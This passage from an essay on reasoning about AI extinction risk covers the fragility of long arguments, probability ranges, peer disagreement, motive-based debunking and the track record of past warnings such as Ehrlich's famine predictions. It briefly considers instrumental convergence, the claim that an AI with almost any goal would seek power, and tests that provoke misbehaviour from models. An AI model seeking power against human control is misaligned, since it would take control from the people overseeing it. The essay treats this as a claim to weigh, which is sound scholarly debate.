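Sceptics are reluctant to rely on arguments with many steps, and they have some good reasons. If each of ten steps has an independent 5% chance of containing a serious mistake, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Engineers find their mistakes when a bridge sways or a program crashes, but an argument about systems that don't yet exist can't be tested this way. A missing fact can also ruin careful work. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His estimate was far too low because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat.

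An argument may also need a stronger premise than its supporters have defended. Instrumental convergence, for example, is the claim that almost any goal gives an AI reason to seek power. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the case for catastrophe rests on a strong version of this claim, and that none of the leading defences establishes it. Showing that an AI would seek so much power that humanity would lose its own takes much more than showing that money and influence are useful for many purposes. A good check is to write each premise as strongly as the conclusion requires, and then see whether the evidence supports it.

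Carlsmith shares some of this distrust. His picture feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are usually wrong. He says he tried to allow for that in his figures.

But distrust of long arguments doesn't favour either side. The case for RHIC's safety was also a long theoretical argument, and so is the case that AI will improve slowly, companies will adopt it gradually, early accidents will lead to good rules and those rules will still work on much more capable systems. Finding a mistake in an argument for danger removes a reason to expect disaster, but it only returns you to the probability you would have given without that argument, which may not be close to zero.

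How the steps fit together matters more than how many there are. In a chain, every step has to hold. But Giddings and Mangano's 2008 study of black hole risk at the Large Hadron Collider is more like a set of backups. They first argued that any black holes would evaporate at once. In case they didn't, the second argument was that they would also keep their electric charge, and they would have to lose it to be dangerous when naturally produced black holes weren't. In case that was wrong too, Giddings and Mangano used the observed ages of dense stars to show that a black hole would need longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the Earth. If three independent arguments each had a 10% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a thousand.

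People in the AI dispute can sort their own reasons in this way. A concerned person who says that AI could cause a catastrophe through war, misuse or its own pursuit of power has three routes, and an objection to one does not rule out the other two. A sceptic may likewise have several independent reasons to expect safety. But if all of either person's reasons depend on the same assumption, such as one about how quickly AI can improve itself, they have only one argument.

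Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the work, and having one team assess the risk while another looks for faults. Where an estimate of large disasters also implies predictions about smaller, more common ones, they recommend testing those predictions. This is probably the fairest demand that empirically minded sceptics can make of people worried about AI. A theory on which advanced AI will seek power should make some prediction about how often weaker systems will do so, and under what conditions.

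### Giving a range

Someone who has done all this may still not trust the resulting figure very much. Some people conclude that such probabilities are too unreliable to use at all. Lohn proposes the less drastic remedy of reporting Belief and Plausibility. In his example of the half-seen die, these were the lowest and highest chances of rolling a star that the visible faces allowed.

To get Belief and Plausibility, Lohn would ask an expert not only for the usual probability but also how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Belief is the strength of the evidence for the catastrophe, and Plausibility is 100% minus the strength of the evidence against it. The difference between the two is ignorance.

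This can expose a disagreement that single probabilities hide. Lohn shows that the two camps could in principle have exactly the same Belief:

| | Evidence for catastrophe | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

These two people agree about how strong the case for catastrophe is. They disagree about the case for safety and about how much anyone knows, so discussing more arguments for danger would not address their disagreement. Lohn doubts that the real camps are like this, since their stated reasons suggest that they also disagree about the evidence for catastrophe, although nobody asked them the extra questions.

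Ignorance also affects what we should conclude from several experts. Suppose two independent experts have evidence that supports catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If the rest of each assessment is ignorance, the two sets of evidence reinforce each other and justify a combined Belief of 32%. If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, most of what each expert knows is reassuring, and the combined Belief is only 3% or 4%, depending on the method. Lohn admits that people have had more practice at estimating probabilities than at estimating Belief.

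The approach works well with the correction for flawed arguments. Instead of guessing what the risk would be if your argument fails, you can let it be anything from 0 to 100%. An estimate of 0.12% with a 10% chance of a flaw then becomes a range from about 0.11% to 10.1%. An estimate of 90% with a 20% chance of a flaw becomes a range from 72% to 92%. The very low estimate depends far more on the soundness of its argument than was apparent from the single figure.

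A range is a more honest report of what someone knows, but it isn't always enough for them to decide what to do. If a safety measure would be worth adopting whether the risk is 0.11% or 10.1%, they can support it without choosing between the two. If it would be worth adopting only above 2%, they still have to judge how likely extinction is if their argument is wrong.

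## Arguments that count equally against the person using them

People in the AI dispute often criticise the other side for faults they have themselves. For example, someone who calls a high estimate of extinction risk a guess usually has a low estimate that is also a guess. Philosophers have studied a clear case of this problem, in which a rule for handling disagreement causes trouble for the people who accept it.

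### Disagreeing about disagreement

Conciliationism is the view that you should move your opinion towards that of a peer who disagrees with you. Many able people reject it, so conciliationists seem to have to become less sure of it themselves. Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, imagines Connie, who is 99% sure of conciliationism, and Steadman, an equally good philosopher who is just as sure that people may stand firm when a peer disagrees. They still disagree after a long discussion, so Connie does what her view requires and lowers her confidence in it to about 50%.

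But she now doubts the rule she has just followed. If Steadman's rule is right, she should have stayed at 99%. She gives each rule half the weight and goes up to about 75%. That makes her more confident in conciliationism again, so she decides she has gone up too far and comes down to about 62%. The philosopher Matt Weiner showed that there is a figure at which she can stop. If Connie had started at 100% and Steadman had given her view no chance at all, her final confidence c would satisfy this equation:

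c = c × 0.5 + (1 − c) × 1

The solution is 2/3.

Elga argues that conciliationism is inconsistent. Suppose it requires you to lower your confidence in some other theory from 90% to 52% because people disagree with you. People also disagree about conciliationism, so it requires you to doubt conciliationism too. If you doubt it, you should presumably move less than it requires and stay above 52%, which contradicts the first requirement. Elga proposes an exception, under which you should move toward the other side's view on most subjects but not on how to handle disagreement.

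The exception looks like special pleading. Elga defends it by imagining that the magazine *Consumer Reports* has rated itself the best consumer magazine for 28 years in a row. A reader complains that the editors are strict about toasters but not about themselves. The editors can reply that they can't consistently recommend a toaster while saying that a magazine with the opposite recommendations gives better advice. Elga thinks any basic rule for forming beliefs likewise has to be firm about its own correctness.

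Christensen objects that people reach Elga's exception by ordinary philosophical reasoning, which often goes wrong. Someone who stays certain of it while better philosophers reject it must think that they are unusually reliable on this topic or that they got it right by luck, and they have no good reason to think either. Weintraub, in *Who's Afraid of Disagreement about Disagreement?*, adds that a magazine can rank itself first only if it does best on the tests it gives its rivals, and conciliationism seems to fail its own test.

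Christensen solves this by accepting that two good ideals can conflict. One is to respect evidence that you have made a mistake, and the other is to keep your confidence in line with what you think the evidence supports. When you have reason to doubt the rule itself, you may be unable to do both fully. He admits that this is uncomfortable, but thinks an ideal can be correct even if people sometimes have to violate it.

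John Pittard looked for a better reason to exempt conciliationism from its own advice. In Weintraub's account of Pittard's argument, Connie can defer to Steadman's conclusion by becoming less confident, or to his way of reasoning by standing firm as he would. She can't do both, so standing firm is no less respectful than giving way. Weintraub replies that this is hardly deference, because Connie would use Steadman's way of reasoning only once and her own in every later disagreement.

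Weintraub's solution is to decide how far to trust the rule before using it on anything else. Connie would settle on 2/3 confidence in the rule and then use a mixture of the two rules for every other dispute. If she had started at 80%, against an opponent who was certain the rule was wrong, she would end up at 57%. The contradictory instructions never arise, because she replaces the old rule before she applies it.

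This seems the most useful answer for someone in the AI dispute. Suppose a concerned person at 20% and a sceptic at 0.12% consider each other peers. Full conciliationism would move both to the average, about 10%. If both give it a weight of only 2/3, the concerned person comes down to about 13% and the sceptic goes up to about 7%. Both still move a long way, though less than the full rule requires.

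Philosophers still disagree about whether any repair works. Dixon argues in *No Hope for Conciliationism* that the problem is probably permanent and that people should abandon conciliationism. Fleisher argues in *How to Endorse Conciliationism* that a person can endorse it without believing it.

But this objection gives little support to someone who wants to ignore disagreement, because it applies to almost every form of modesty. Christensen gives the example of a person who thinks about a complex question for ten minutes, then learns that many cleverer people have studied it for a long time and all independently reached the opposite answer. Surely this person should become less confident, but a rule requiring that could also require people to doubt the rule itself, if enough clever people rejected it. The same goes for a rule of distrusting conclusions you reached while drugged. If the objection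 refuted conciliationism, it would refute these rules too.

The opposite strategy, dismissing everyone who disagrees as unreliable, can also count against the person using it. In their introduction to the collection *Disagreement*, Feldman and Warfield (2010) describe how the philosopher Richard Fumerton discounts his peers' objections because philosophers are unreliable on such questions, though he admits that he is a philosopher too. A sceptic who ignores worried experts because nobody can see decades ahead has the same problem, since the sceptic can't see that far either.

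### What a person's motives can show

A debunking argument aims to show that a belief or statement is untrustworthy because its cause has no connection with the truth. For example, a mechanic who earns a commission on repairs tells you that your car needs new brakes. If he would say this whatever their condition, his advice is no evidence that they are worn.

Disregarding a mechanic's word because he earns a commission returns you to the estimate you would have made without him, from the car's age and how it stops. It doesn't show that the brakes are fine. In terms of Bayes' rule, the argument brings the likelihood ratio of his statement down to 1. Someone who raised their estimate of AI risk from 1% to 9% because of what experts said should go back to 1% if those statements turn out to be worthless as evidence, but has no reason to go below 1%. The argument also doesn't affect evidence they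 can check for themselves, just as the mechanic's commission doesn't matter once he shows you a brake pad worn down to the metal.

Most motives make a statement weaker evidence without making it worthless. A mechanic might recommend new brakes for 90% of cars with bad brakes and 70% of cars with good ones, so his recommendation multiplies the odds that your brakes are bad by about 1.3. But if he tells you to keep your old brakes, those odds fall to a third of what they were before he spoke, because he has spoken against his own interest.

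Critics have suggested several motives for fear of AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) suggest that stating a high probability of doom has become a way for people in the AI safety community to show commitment to the cause. They also think that people who believe AI is immensely powerful are more likely to enter the field, where colleagues reinforce the belief. They cite research on how this community forms its views, but give no measurement of how much status a high estimate earns or how much it changes what people say. Their explanation is plausible, as is the related one that working to save humanity gives people a sense of purpose.

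Other critics point to financial motives. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru calls the extinction story a diversion used by people who invest heavily in AI companies. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that companies use the story to look responsible while drawing attention away from the harm they already do. *Nature*'s editorial against talk of an AI doomsday claimed that such talk encourages investment and weakens calls for regulation.

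Swoboda and colleagues combine these complaints into the Distraction Argument. According to this argument, talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI causes today because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, and turns companies' and politicians' attention to the future.

The argument is weak on cause and effect. Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of extinction caused this. They think it more likely that ChatGPT both attracted investors and made people worry. More investment might also pay for work on present harms. Academics, politicians and members of civil society signed a public statement about extinction risk alongside executives, whose financial interests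 they don't share.

One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. A critic could use that to dismiss the paper, but anyone can check its claim that the causal evidence is missing.

Even if the Distraction Argument were sound, it would give us no evidence about how likely extinction is, because a true warning can also distract people or let someone profit.

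People who are concerned about extinction risk can also attribute sceptics' views to their motives. Those who earn their living from AI have a motive to think it safe, researchers may not want to believe that their life's work could kill everyone, and anybody would find it more comfortable to expect the world to carry on. Nick Clegg, for example, dismissed much of the speculation about AI's future abilities while he was Meta's president of global affairs. His job gave him a motive to be sceptical, but that doesn't show that the motive produced his opinion. To show that, a critic would need to know whether people in his position change their minds when they change employers.

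If these stories are right, AI companies might gain both from frightening talk, which attracts investment, and from reassuring talk, which keeps regulators away. Knowing that a company wants money therefore doesn't tell you which of its statements to discount. Cases where someone gives something up to express an opinion are more informative. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, said he left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. That makes a financial explanation of his warnings less likely, though he could still be motivated by pride or simply be mistaken. An AI safety researcher who publicly concluded that the risk was negligible would deserve the same credit.

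### Arguments that people went looking for

A community that spends years looking for reasons to worry will find more of them than one that doesn't, even if there is no danger. This selection affects which arguments exist for anyone to read, so it is a different problem from who answers surveys.

Imagine that 100 people each spend a year looking for a persuasive argument that AI will cause a catastrophe. Each has a 10% chance of finding one if the danger is real, and a 5% chance of finding a persuasive but mistaken one if it isn't. Here is what you could conclude from their success, if they worked independently:

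| What you learn | What it favours |
|---|---|
| At least one person succeeded | Almost nothing, since this is over 99% likely either way |
| Exactly five succeeded | Safety, by about 5 to 1 |
| Exactly ten succeeded | Danger, by about 8 to 1 |

Someone who reads five persuasive arguments, and doesn't know that another 95 people looked for one and found nothing, may become more worried when they should become less worried. The real numbers are unknown, and nobody publishes a list of the frightening ideas that did not hold up.

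People worried about extinction risk can reasonably reply that it doesn't matter how many people searched for an argument once you can check each step yourself. A proof found by one mathematician is no weaker because 999 others looked for it and failed. People also tend to search where they have some reason to expect a result, so the search may be a sign of danger. And those who are worried have sometimes paid for criticism of their own case, as Open Philanthropy did when it asked reviewers to assess the six steps of Carlsmith's argument.

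The first reply is strong for a mathematical proof but weaker for an argument about the 2060s, because nobody can check such an argument completely. Readers have to judge whether its steps are plausible, and a search through many arguments will tend to find the ones that seem most plausible. The number of other arguments its supporters tried therefore matters more when readers have to take more of the argument on trust.

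People who never looked for reasons to worry have the opposite problem. A researcher who hasn't read the case for danger can report that nothing has persuaded them, but that isn't evidence against the case. It would be evidence if they had searched properly and still found nothing convincing.

Sceptics can also fairly say that few people have looked for the best arguments for their side. Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any scholarly work that carefully develops the case against extinction risk, although newspapers and blogs had covered it widely. The best sceptical arguments may therefore be better than the ones most people have heard. So refuting the popular versions, as Swoboda and colleagues set out to do, gives only limited support to people who worry about the risk.

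You can partly correct for a one-sided search by spending equal time looking for arguments on each side and writing down the ones that failed as well as those that convinced you. If you have spent 50 hours on reasons for fear and two on reasons for doubt, your list of doubts is shorter mainly because you spent less time on it.

### Whether the probabilities are too unreliable to use

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of extinction risk from AI. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter in only three ways.

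Forecasters have no past cases that closely resemble extinction by AI. Animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution reveal little about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. Insurers, by contrast, can estimate the risk of car accidents from past drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%.

A forecaster can also calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out from the physics how often much larger ones should happen. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

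That leaves personal judgement, and informed people's judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the graph. Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

A good forecasting record wouldn't help much either, because exaggerating tiny risks barely worsens a forecaster's score on ordinary measures. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never forecasts below 1%. They forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Each would have to make around 100 million forecasts for the more accurate one to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, and around a trillion for the Brier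 score.

Their conclusion that nobody can detect this kind of exaggeration in practice is too strong. The enormous numbers arise because most of the forecasts concern ordinary events and the two people answer different questions. If both forecast the same 300 events, each with a true chance of one in a million, almost certainly none would happen. The record would then favour the person who said one in a million over the person who said 1% by about 20 to 1. Finding 300 suitable questions would still be hard, as would showing that skill at answering them carries over to AI.

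Narayanan and Kapoor are right that underestimating a risk hurts a forecaster's score sooner than overestimating it. If the true chance of each of the 300 events were 1%, there would be a 95% chance that at least one happened, and a single one would ruin the logarithmic score of someone who had said one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages forecasters to choose the top of their range. But someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report the average, about 0.5%, even though that is half the top of the range and 5,000 times the bottom.

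Most of the case against high estimates applies equally to low ones. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% has no better past cases, theory or track record to rely on for this question than someone who puts it at 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor write that even the superforecasters' figures may be vast overestimates, but by the same reasoning they may be vast underestimates. If an estimate is unreliable, people should consider a wide range of risks possible rather than conclude that the risk is low.

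Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk. They find those reasons less persuasive, but their main answer is that high estimates carry a heavier burden of proof because people are using them to argue for laws that restrict freedom, such as limits on releasing AI models that anyone can copy and modify. A government needs to justify such laws to the people they disadvantage. If people ever demanded restrictions because the risk was low, Narayanan and Kapoor would examine low estimates just as strictly.

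This is a reasonable principle about who must justify a law, but it can't show that the risk is low. Even for laws, it assumes that developing AI is an exercise of freedom that affects nobody else. Someone who wants to keep explosives in a shared cellar is also exercising a freedom, but most neighbours would expect that person to prove it was safe. The two camps disagree partly about whether AI is more like the explosives or like a harmless hobby.

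Narayanan and Kapoor also make a confident claim about the risk, as a reader commenting on their essay noticed. They say that restricting AI development is likely to increase it. It's hard to see how anyone could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. They recommend policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible, and the reader suggests that such policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. That seems the better standard, since it applies equally to both camps.

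People often estimate the risk of AI extinction without saying what safeguards they assume. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, people would probably try to push it off course. Someone certain that they would succeed could put the risk near zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the mission, because the estimate assumes the mission goes ahead. Similarly, some sceptics give low estimates partly because they expect the first serious accidents to lead to strict rules. They can't then use those estimates to argue that strict rules are unnecessary. People who are worried about extinction make a similar mistake if they assume that nobody will add safeguards and then present the result as a forecast.

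### How to reverse a criticism

You can test a criticism by turning it on your own side:

1. Write it down as a list of premises and a conclusion.
2. Exchange the two sides throughout, so that "danger" becomes "safety" and "the concerned" become "the sceptics".
3. Ask whether each premise is still true, and demand the same quality of evidence as you did before.
4. Cross out whatever applies equally to both sides, and keep only the difference.
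5. Decide whether that difference concerns the size of the risk, the weight of someone's opinion or what governments should do.

The third step prevents false balance. Suppose a restaurant owner says that the kitchen is clean, and an inspector says that it's filthy. The argument "the owner is paid, so ignore him" can be reversed to "the inspector is paid, so ignore her". But the inspector gets the same salary whatever she reports, while the owner could lose his business, so the criticism still counts against him.

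Someone worried about AI risk might say, "People at AI companies would lose money if everyone thought AI was dangerous, so we can ignore their doubts." A sceptic could say the same of people at AI safety organisations, who would lose money if everyone thought AI was harmless. The premise is roughly true of both groups. Companies have much more money at stake, but employees are tempted mainly by their own salaries and careers. This is a reason to give somewhat less weight to the views of employees on both sides. It doesn't apply to sceptics outside the industry, such as most superforecasters, so it can't explain away scepticism in general.

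A sceptic might say, "People who work on extinction risk mostly believed in it before they started, so their agreement is weak evidence." The reverse argument is, "People who work on machine learning mostly believed that it couldn't cause extinction before they started, so their agreement is weak evidence." Its premise is much less convincing, because people enter machine learning for many reasons and don't need any opinion about extinction. The argument therefore does more to weaken the agreement among people who work on extinction risk, although nobody has measured how much more.

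That difference affects how much each person's opinion should count. The following invented figures show how, for safety researchers and for outsiders who have studied the question:

| Who gives an opinion | Chance they are worried if the danger is real | Chance they are worried if it isn't | If worried, multiply the odds of danger by | If doubtful, multiply the odds of danger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
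| Safety researcher | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Outsider | 40% | 20% | 2 | 0.75 |

With these figures, a safety researcher's worry is little evidence of danger, because most safety researchers would be worried anyway. An outsider's worry is much stronger evidence. The sceptic who made the criticism should therefore pay particular attention to outsiders who became worried after studying the arguments, and people who are already worried should pay the same attention to safety researchers who came to doubt those arguments.

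## What became of earlier warnings of catastrophe

Sceptics often argue that people have predicted catastrophe many times and been wrong, so warnings about AI are probably wrong too. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) makes this argument by comparing Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who in the 1960s predicted mass starvation. It also repeats a question from Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich: how many years does the world have to carry on before a prophet of doom admits that his reasons were wrong?

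The strength of this outside-view argument depends on how often earlier warnings failed and how closely the warnings about AI resemble them. Ehrlich's failed warning can't establish either by itself, but it shows what to look for when checking an old prediction.

### The famines Ehrlich predicted

Ehrlich and his wife Anne wrote *The Population Bomb* (1968), which began, "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." In the prologue, they predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. They doubted that India could feed another 200 million people by 1980. Ehrlich also said he would take an even bet that England would not exist in 2000. Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms* describes these warnings as overstated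 but plausible at the time, since older scientists had been saying similar things.

Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), a hostile obituary, gives figures for what happened instead:

| | Around 1970 | 2023 or later |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 3.5 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Deaths each year per 1,000 people | 12 | 8 |
| Undernourished people in developing countries | 37% | 8.2% |
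| Life expectancy at birth | 57 years | 73 years |

Ehrlich estimated in 2009 that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968. Even if he was right, those deaths occurred over 40 years rather than the ten he had predicted, and the world's death rate fell.

The Ehrlichs later defended the book partly by saying that warnings like theirs had led people to act. Farmers did grow far more food than the book predicted. But Ehrlich wrote in the prologue that the famines would come in spite of any crash programme, so a successful programme would show this prediction was wrong. If he had written that hundreds of millions would starve unless harvests grew quickly, the same events would have been consistent with his warning.

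People worried about AI can check whether their predictions included a date. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI is that everyone dies. That prediction can fail only if somebody builds such an AI, so the years that pass before then don't count against it. Anyone who also gave a date by which it would happen was wrong about the timing if that date passes and it hasn't happened.

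### A bet on five metals

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged Ehrlich to bet on whether raw materials would become scarcer. Ehrlich and his colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the basket cost more than $1,000 in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if the basket cost less. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, because the basket had lost about 58% of its real value.

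Simon was lucky in the decade his bet covered. In 2010 the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski calculated that he would have won the same bet only 38.4% of the time over other periods between 1900 and 2008. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that Simon would have lost on four of the five metals if the bet had run from 1980 to 2011. However, a broader index of commodity prices fell between 1934 and 2013, so the result also depends on which materials one counts.

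The result was therefore weak evidence about scarcity. Suppose Simon would win 60% of such bets if resources were becoming more plentiful and 35% if they were running short. His win should then raise the odds that they were becoming more plentiful by a factor of only about 1.7.

When Simon offered to bet again, Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed 15 trends for the years up to 2004, including rising temperatures, more carbon dioxide and less cropland per person. Simon refused, comparing the offer to a bet on the condition of a running track when he wanted to bet on how fast the athletes would run. Less cropland per person, for example, may only mean that each field produces more. If he had accepted, he would have lost on 11 of the 15.

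Ehrlich lost a bet on metal prices and would have won one on the environment, but neither tested his prediction of famine. Bets on AI's test scores similarly don't show whether AI will cause human extinction.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Anyone can support either side by choosing memorable cases, so studies that collected many warnings and checked them all are more useful. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) collected 88 claims that governments had acted against dangers that turned out not to exist, many of them from a few books by critics of regulation, and compared each claim with the current scientific evidence. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner), a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), gives a fuller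 account.

To count as a false positive, a case had to meet two conditions. Regulators must have suspected a risk and taken measures against it, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence", defined as 67% to 95%, that the suspected risk wasn't there. The 88 cases fell into these categories:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
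| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon, which also prevent botulism |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and colleagues concluded that fear of false alarms is not a good argument against precaution. But they counted a warning as a false alarm only if it had led a government to restrict something. Their four false alarms therefore don't include the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, which was false and frightened many parents, because no government restricted the vaccine. That definition makes sense in a study of regulation, but someone who wants to know how often frightening claims are true should count the MMR claim as a false alarm.

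The original four false alarms are less than 5% of the 88 cases, but the share is much higher under other definitions. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false, there would be 15 false alarms and 28 real risks, making 35% of those 43 cases false. If all 32 uncertain cases were false as well, the share would rise to 63% of 75 cases. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently.

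These percentages measure how reliable the critics were, not what share of all warnings prove false. The list contains only warnings that somebody had called a false alarm, so it leaves out dangers that nobody disputes and mistaken warnings that everyone has forgotten. Of the 88 warnings the critics had dismissed, 28, or about a third, concerned real risks. The list included damage to the ozone layer and global warming. A sceptic who relies on a list of failed prophecies should check each entry before counting it.

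### How careful people came to be wrong

The four false positives don't have much in common, but two of them show how a reasonable warning can fail.

In January 1976 a new strain of flu made 12 soldiers ill at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one of them died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. It also fitted three theories about when epidemics return, and scientists knew of no new strain that had appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, but the epidemic never came. About 40 million people got the vaccine before officials stopped the programme because recipients were developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, at a rate of one in 100,000 to 200,000, compared with less than one in a million among other people.

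Some evidence had suggested that the danger was smaller than officials feared. Researchers in England had injected six volunteers with the virus, and four developed only minor symptoms. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the epidemic appeared, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. Even so, Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was obviously wrong, given what was at stake. Their main lesson is that people should air disagreements before deciding.

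The warning about the sweetener saccharin was mistaken in another way, since it drew a conclusion about people from a sound experiment on rats. Saccharin does cause bladder cancer in rats, and in 1977 the United States required a warning label. Scientists later concluded that the way it causes cancer in rats doesn't apply to people.

AI researchers face a similar problem when they provoke bad behaviour from a model in an artificial test. Even if the result is correct, we may learn little from it about how systems behave in ordinary use. Such tests can mislead in either direction, since good behaviour in them may not carry over any better.

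### Thirty-one health warnings

The sociologist Allan Mazur wanted to know whether people could have told true warnings from false ones at the start. He studied 31 warnings about technology and health, including warnings about DDT, fluoridated water, nuclear weapons tests and contraceptive pills. The researcher Edward Lawless had identified them as public controversies between 1948 and 1971. Lawless chose cases because they were controversial at the time, so his list didn't depend on how they turned out.

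*True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book in *Resources*, the magazine of the institute that published it, reports that he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. That makes 58% valid, far more than the reputation of such warnings suggests.

Mazur then looked for features that people could have noticed early:

- Warnings were more often true when the news came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution. These proved true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizens' groups.
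- Warnings that appeared on their own were more often true than those that appeared when the news was already full of other health scares.
- It made no difference how much effort journalists or campaigners put into publicising a warning.

The best-known case, Rachel Carson's 1962 warning about DDT in *Silent Spring*, doesn't fit the pattern well. Carson had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and private citizen, and her readers remembered two recent scares, over weedkiller on cranberries and the drug thalidomide. Both facts suggest her warning was doubtful, yet DDT did harm wildlife on a large scale.

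The study is also small. Even if the 31 cases were a random sample of such warnings, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 41% to 74%. Mazur tested the marks on the same cases he found them in, so they would probably work less well on new ones. The 31 cases weren't the whole collection, since Grantome's copy of his grant summary mentions more than 40 case studies.

Deciding how a warning turned out also takes some judgment. Mazur counted the cranberry scare as a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner put it among cases where the evidence is still uncertain.

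### When false alarms are worth having

The European Environment Agency also collected true warnings that people ignored for too long, including those about lead in petrol, second-hand tobacco smoke, vinyl chloride (used to make plastic), and the mercury that poisoned people around Minamata in Japan. The agency found that people had more than enough evidence to act much earlier in these cases, and that businesses had often delayed or obstructed action.

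These cases show that people with money and expertise can reject a true warning for decades, so an industry's rejection of a warning is poor evidence that it is false. The cases can't show how often warnings are true, because the editors looked mainly for failures to act.

How many false alarms people should accept depends on what it costs to heed them. In 2003 the ecologists Stephen Pacala and Simon Levin and the economists Erwin Bulte and John List argued in the journal *Science* that environmental scientists were too slow to raise the alarm. The Daily Princetonian's *Levin rebukes notion of environmental false alarm* (2003) reports that they were answering Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish writer who thought exaggerated fears made people waste money on phantom problems. Pacala and his co-authors thought the health benefits of environmental precautions had been much larger than the costs.

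Suppose scientists issue 100 warnings, of which ten are true. Heeding a warning costs £1 million and, if the warning is true, prevents £20 million of harm. A government that heeds them all spends £100 million and prevents £200 million of harm, even though 90% of its precautions turn out to be unnecessary. It should heed any warning that is more than 5% likely to be true, because 5% of £20 million is £1 million. A government that never acted on a false alarm would almost certainly be ignoring some warnings worth heeding.

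If each precaution cost £5 million, the same government would spend £500 million to prevent £200 million of harm. It should then act only on warnings more than 25% likely to be true.

False alarms can also make people stop listening. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group that campaigns against regulation, attacked the *Science* article in *Environmental Scientists Must Stop Crying Wolf*, which says that alarmism is bad for science and for society. It is fair to include this harm in the calculation. If false alarms led the government to ignore half the warnings, true and false alike, its gain in the cheap case would fall from £100 million to £50 million, and a stronger reaction could leave almost no gain.

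Acting on Ehrlich's warning did harm. His book called for population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (Demsas, 2026) describes Ehrlich's support for pressing India's government to sterilise men who had several children. According to Pessimists Archive, ideas like his led to forced sterilisation in India and to China's one-child policy.

The burden of heeding warnings about AI varies in the same way. Testing a model before release is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent. Stopping all development would be a far larger one, and Pessimists Archive argues that it would kill people whom new medicines could have saved. Someone can therefore think a catastrophe unlikely and still support the tests.

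### Disasters that people prepared for

When people heed a warning and nothing terrible happens, the warning may have been false, or the precautions may have worked. People often can't tell which from the outcome alone.

When a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen, that is strong evidence against the person who predicted it only if people ignored the warning. Suppose a real danger has a 90% chance of causing a disaster if nobody prepares and a 10% chance if people prepare well. If no disaster happens, the odds that the danger was real should fall to a tenth of what they were if nobody prepared, but only to nine-tenths if people prepared well.

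That leaves room for an excuse, because anyone whose prediction fails can say that the warning prevented it. Several kinds of evidence can show whether this is true:

1. Somebody observed the harm, or the process that would cause it, before the precautions took effect.
2. Places that prepared less suffered more.
3. The harm shrank after the precautions began, at about the speed that the theory predicts.
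4. The harm returned when people relaxed the precautions.

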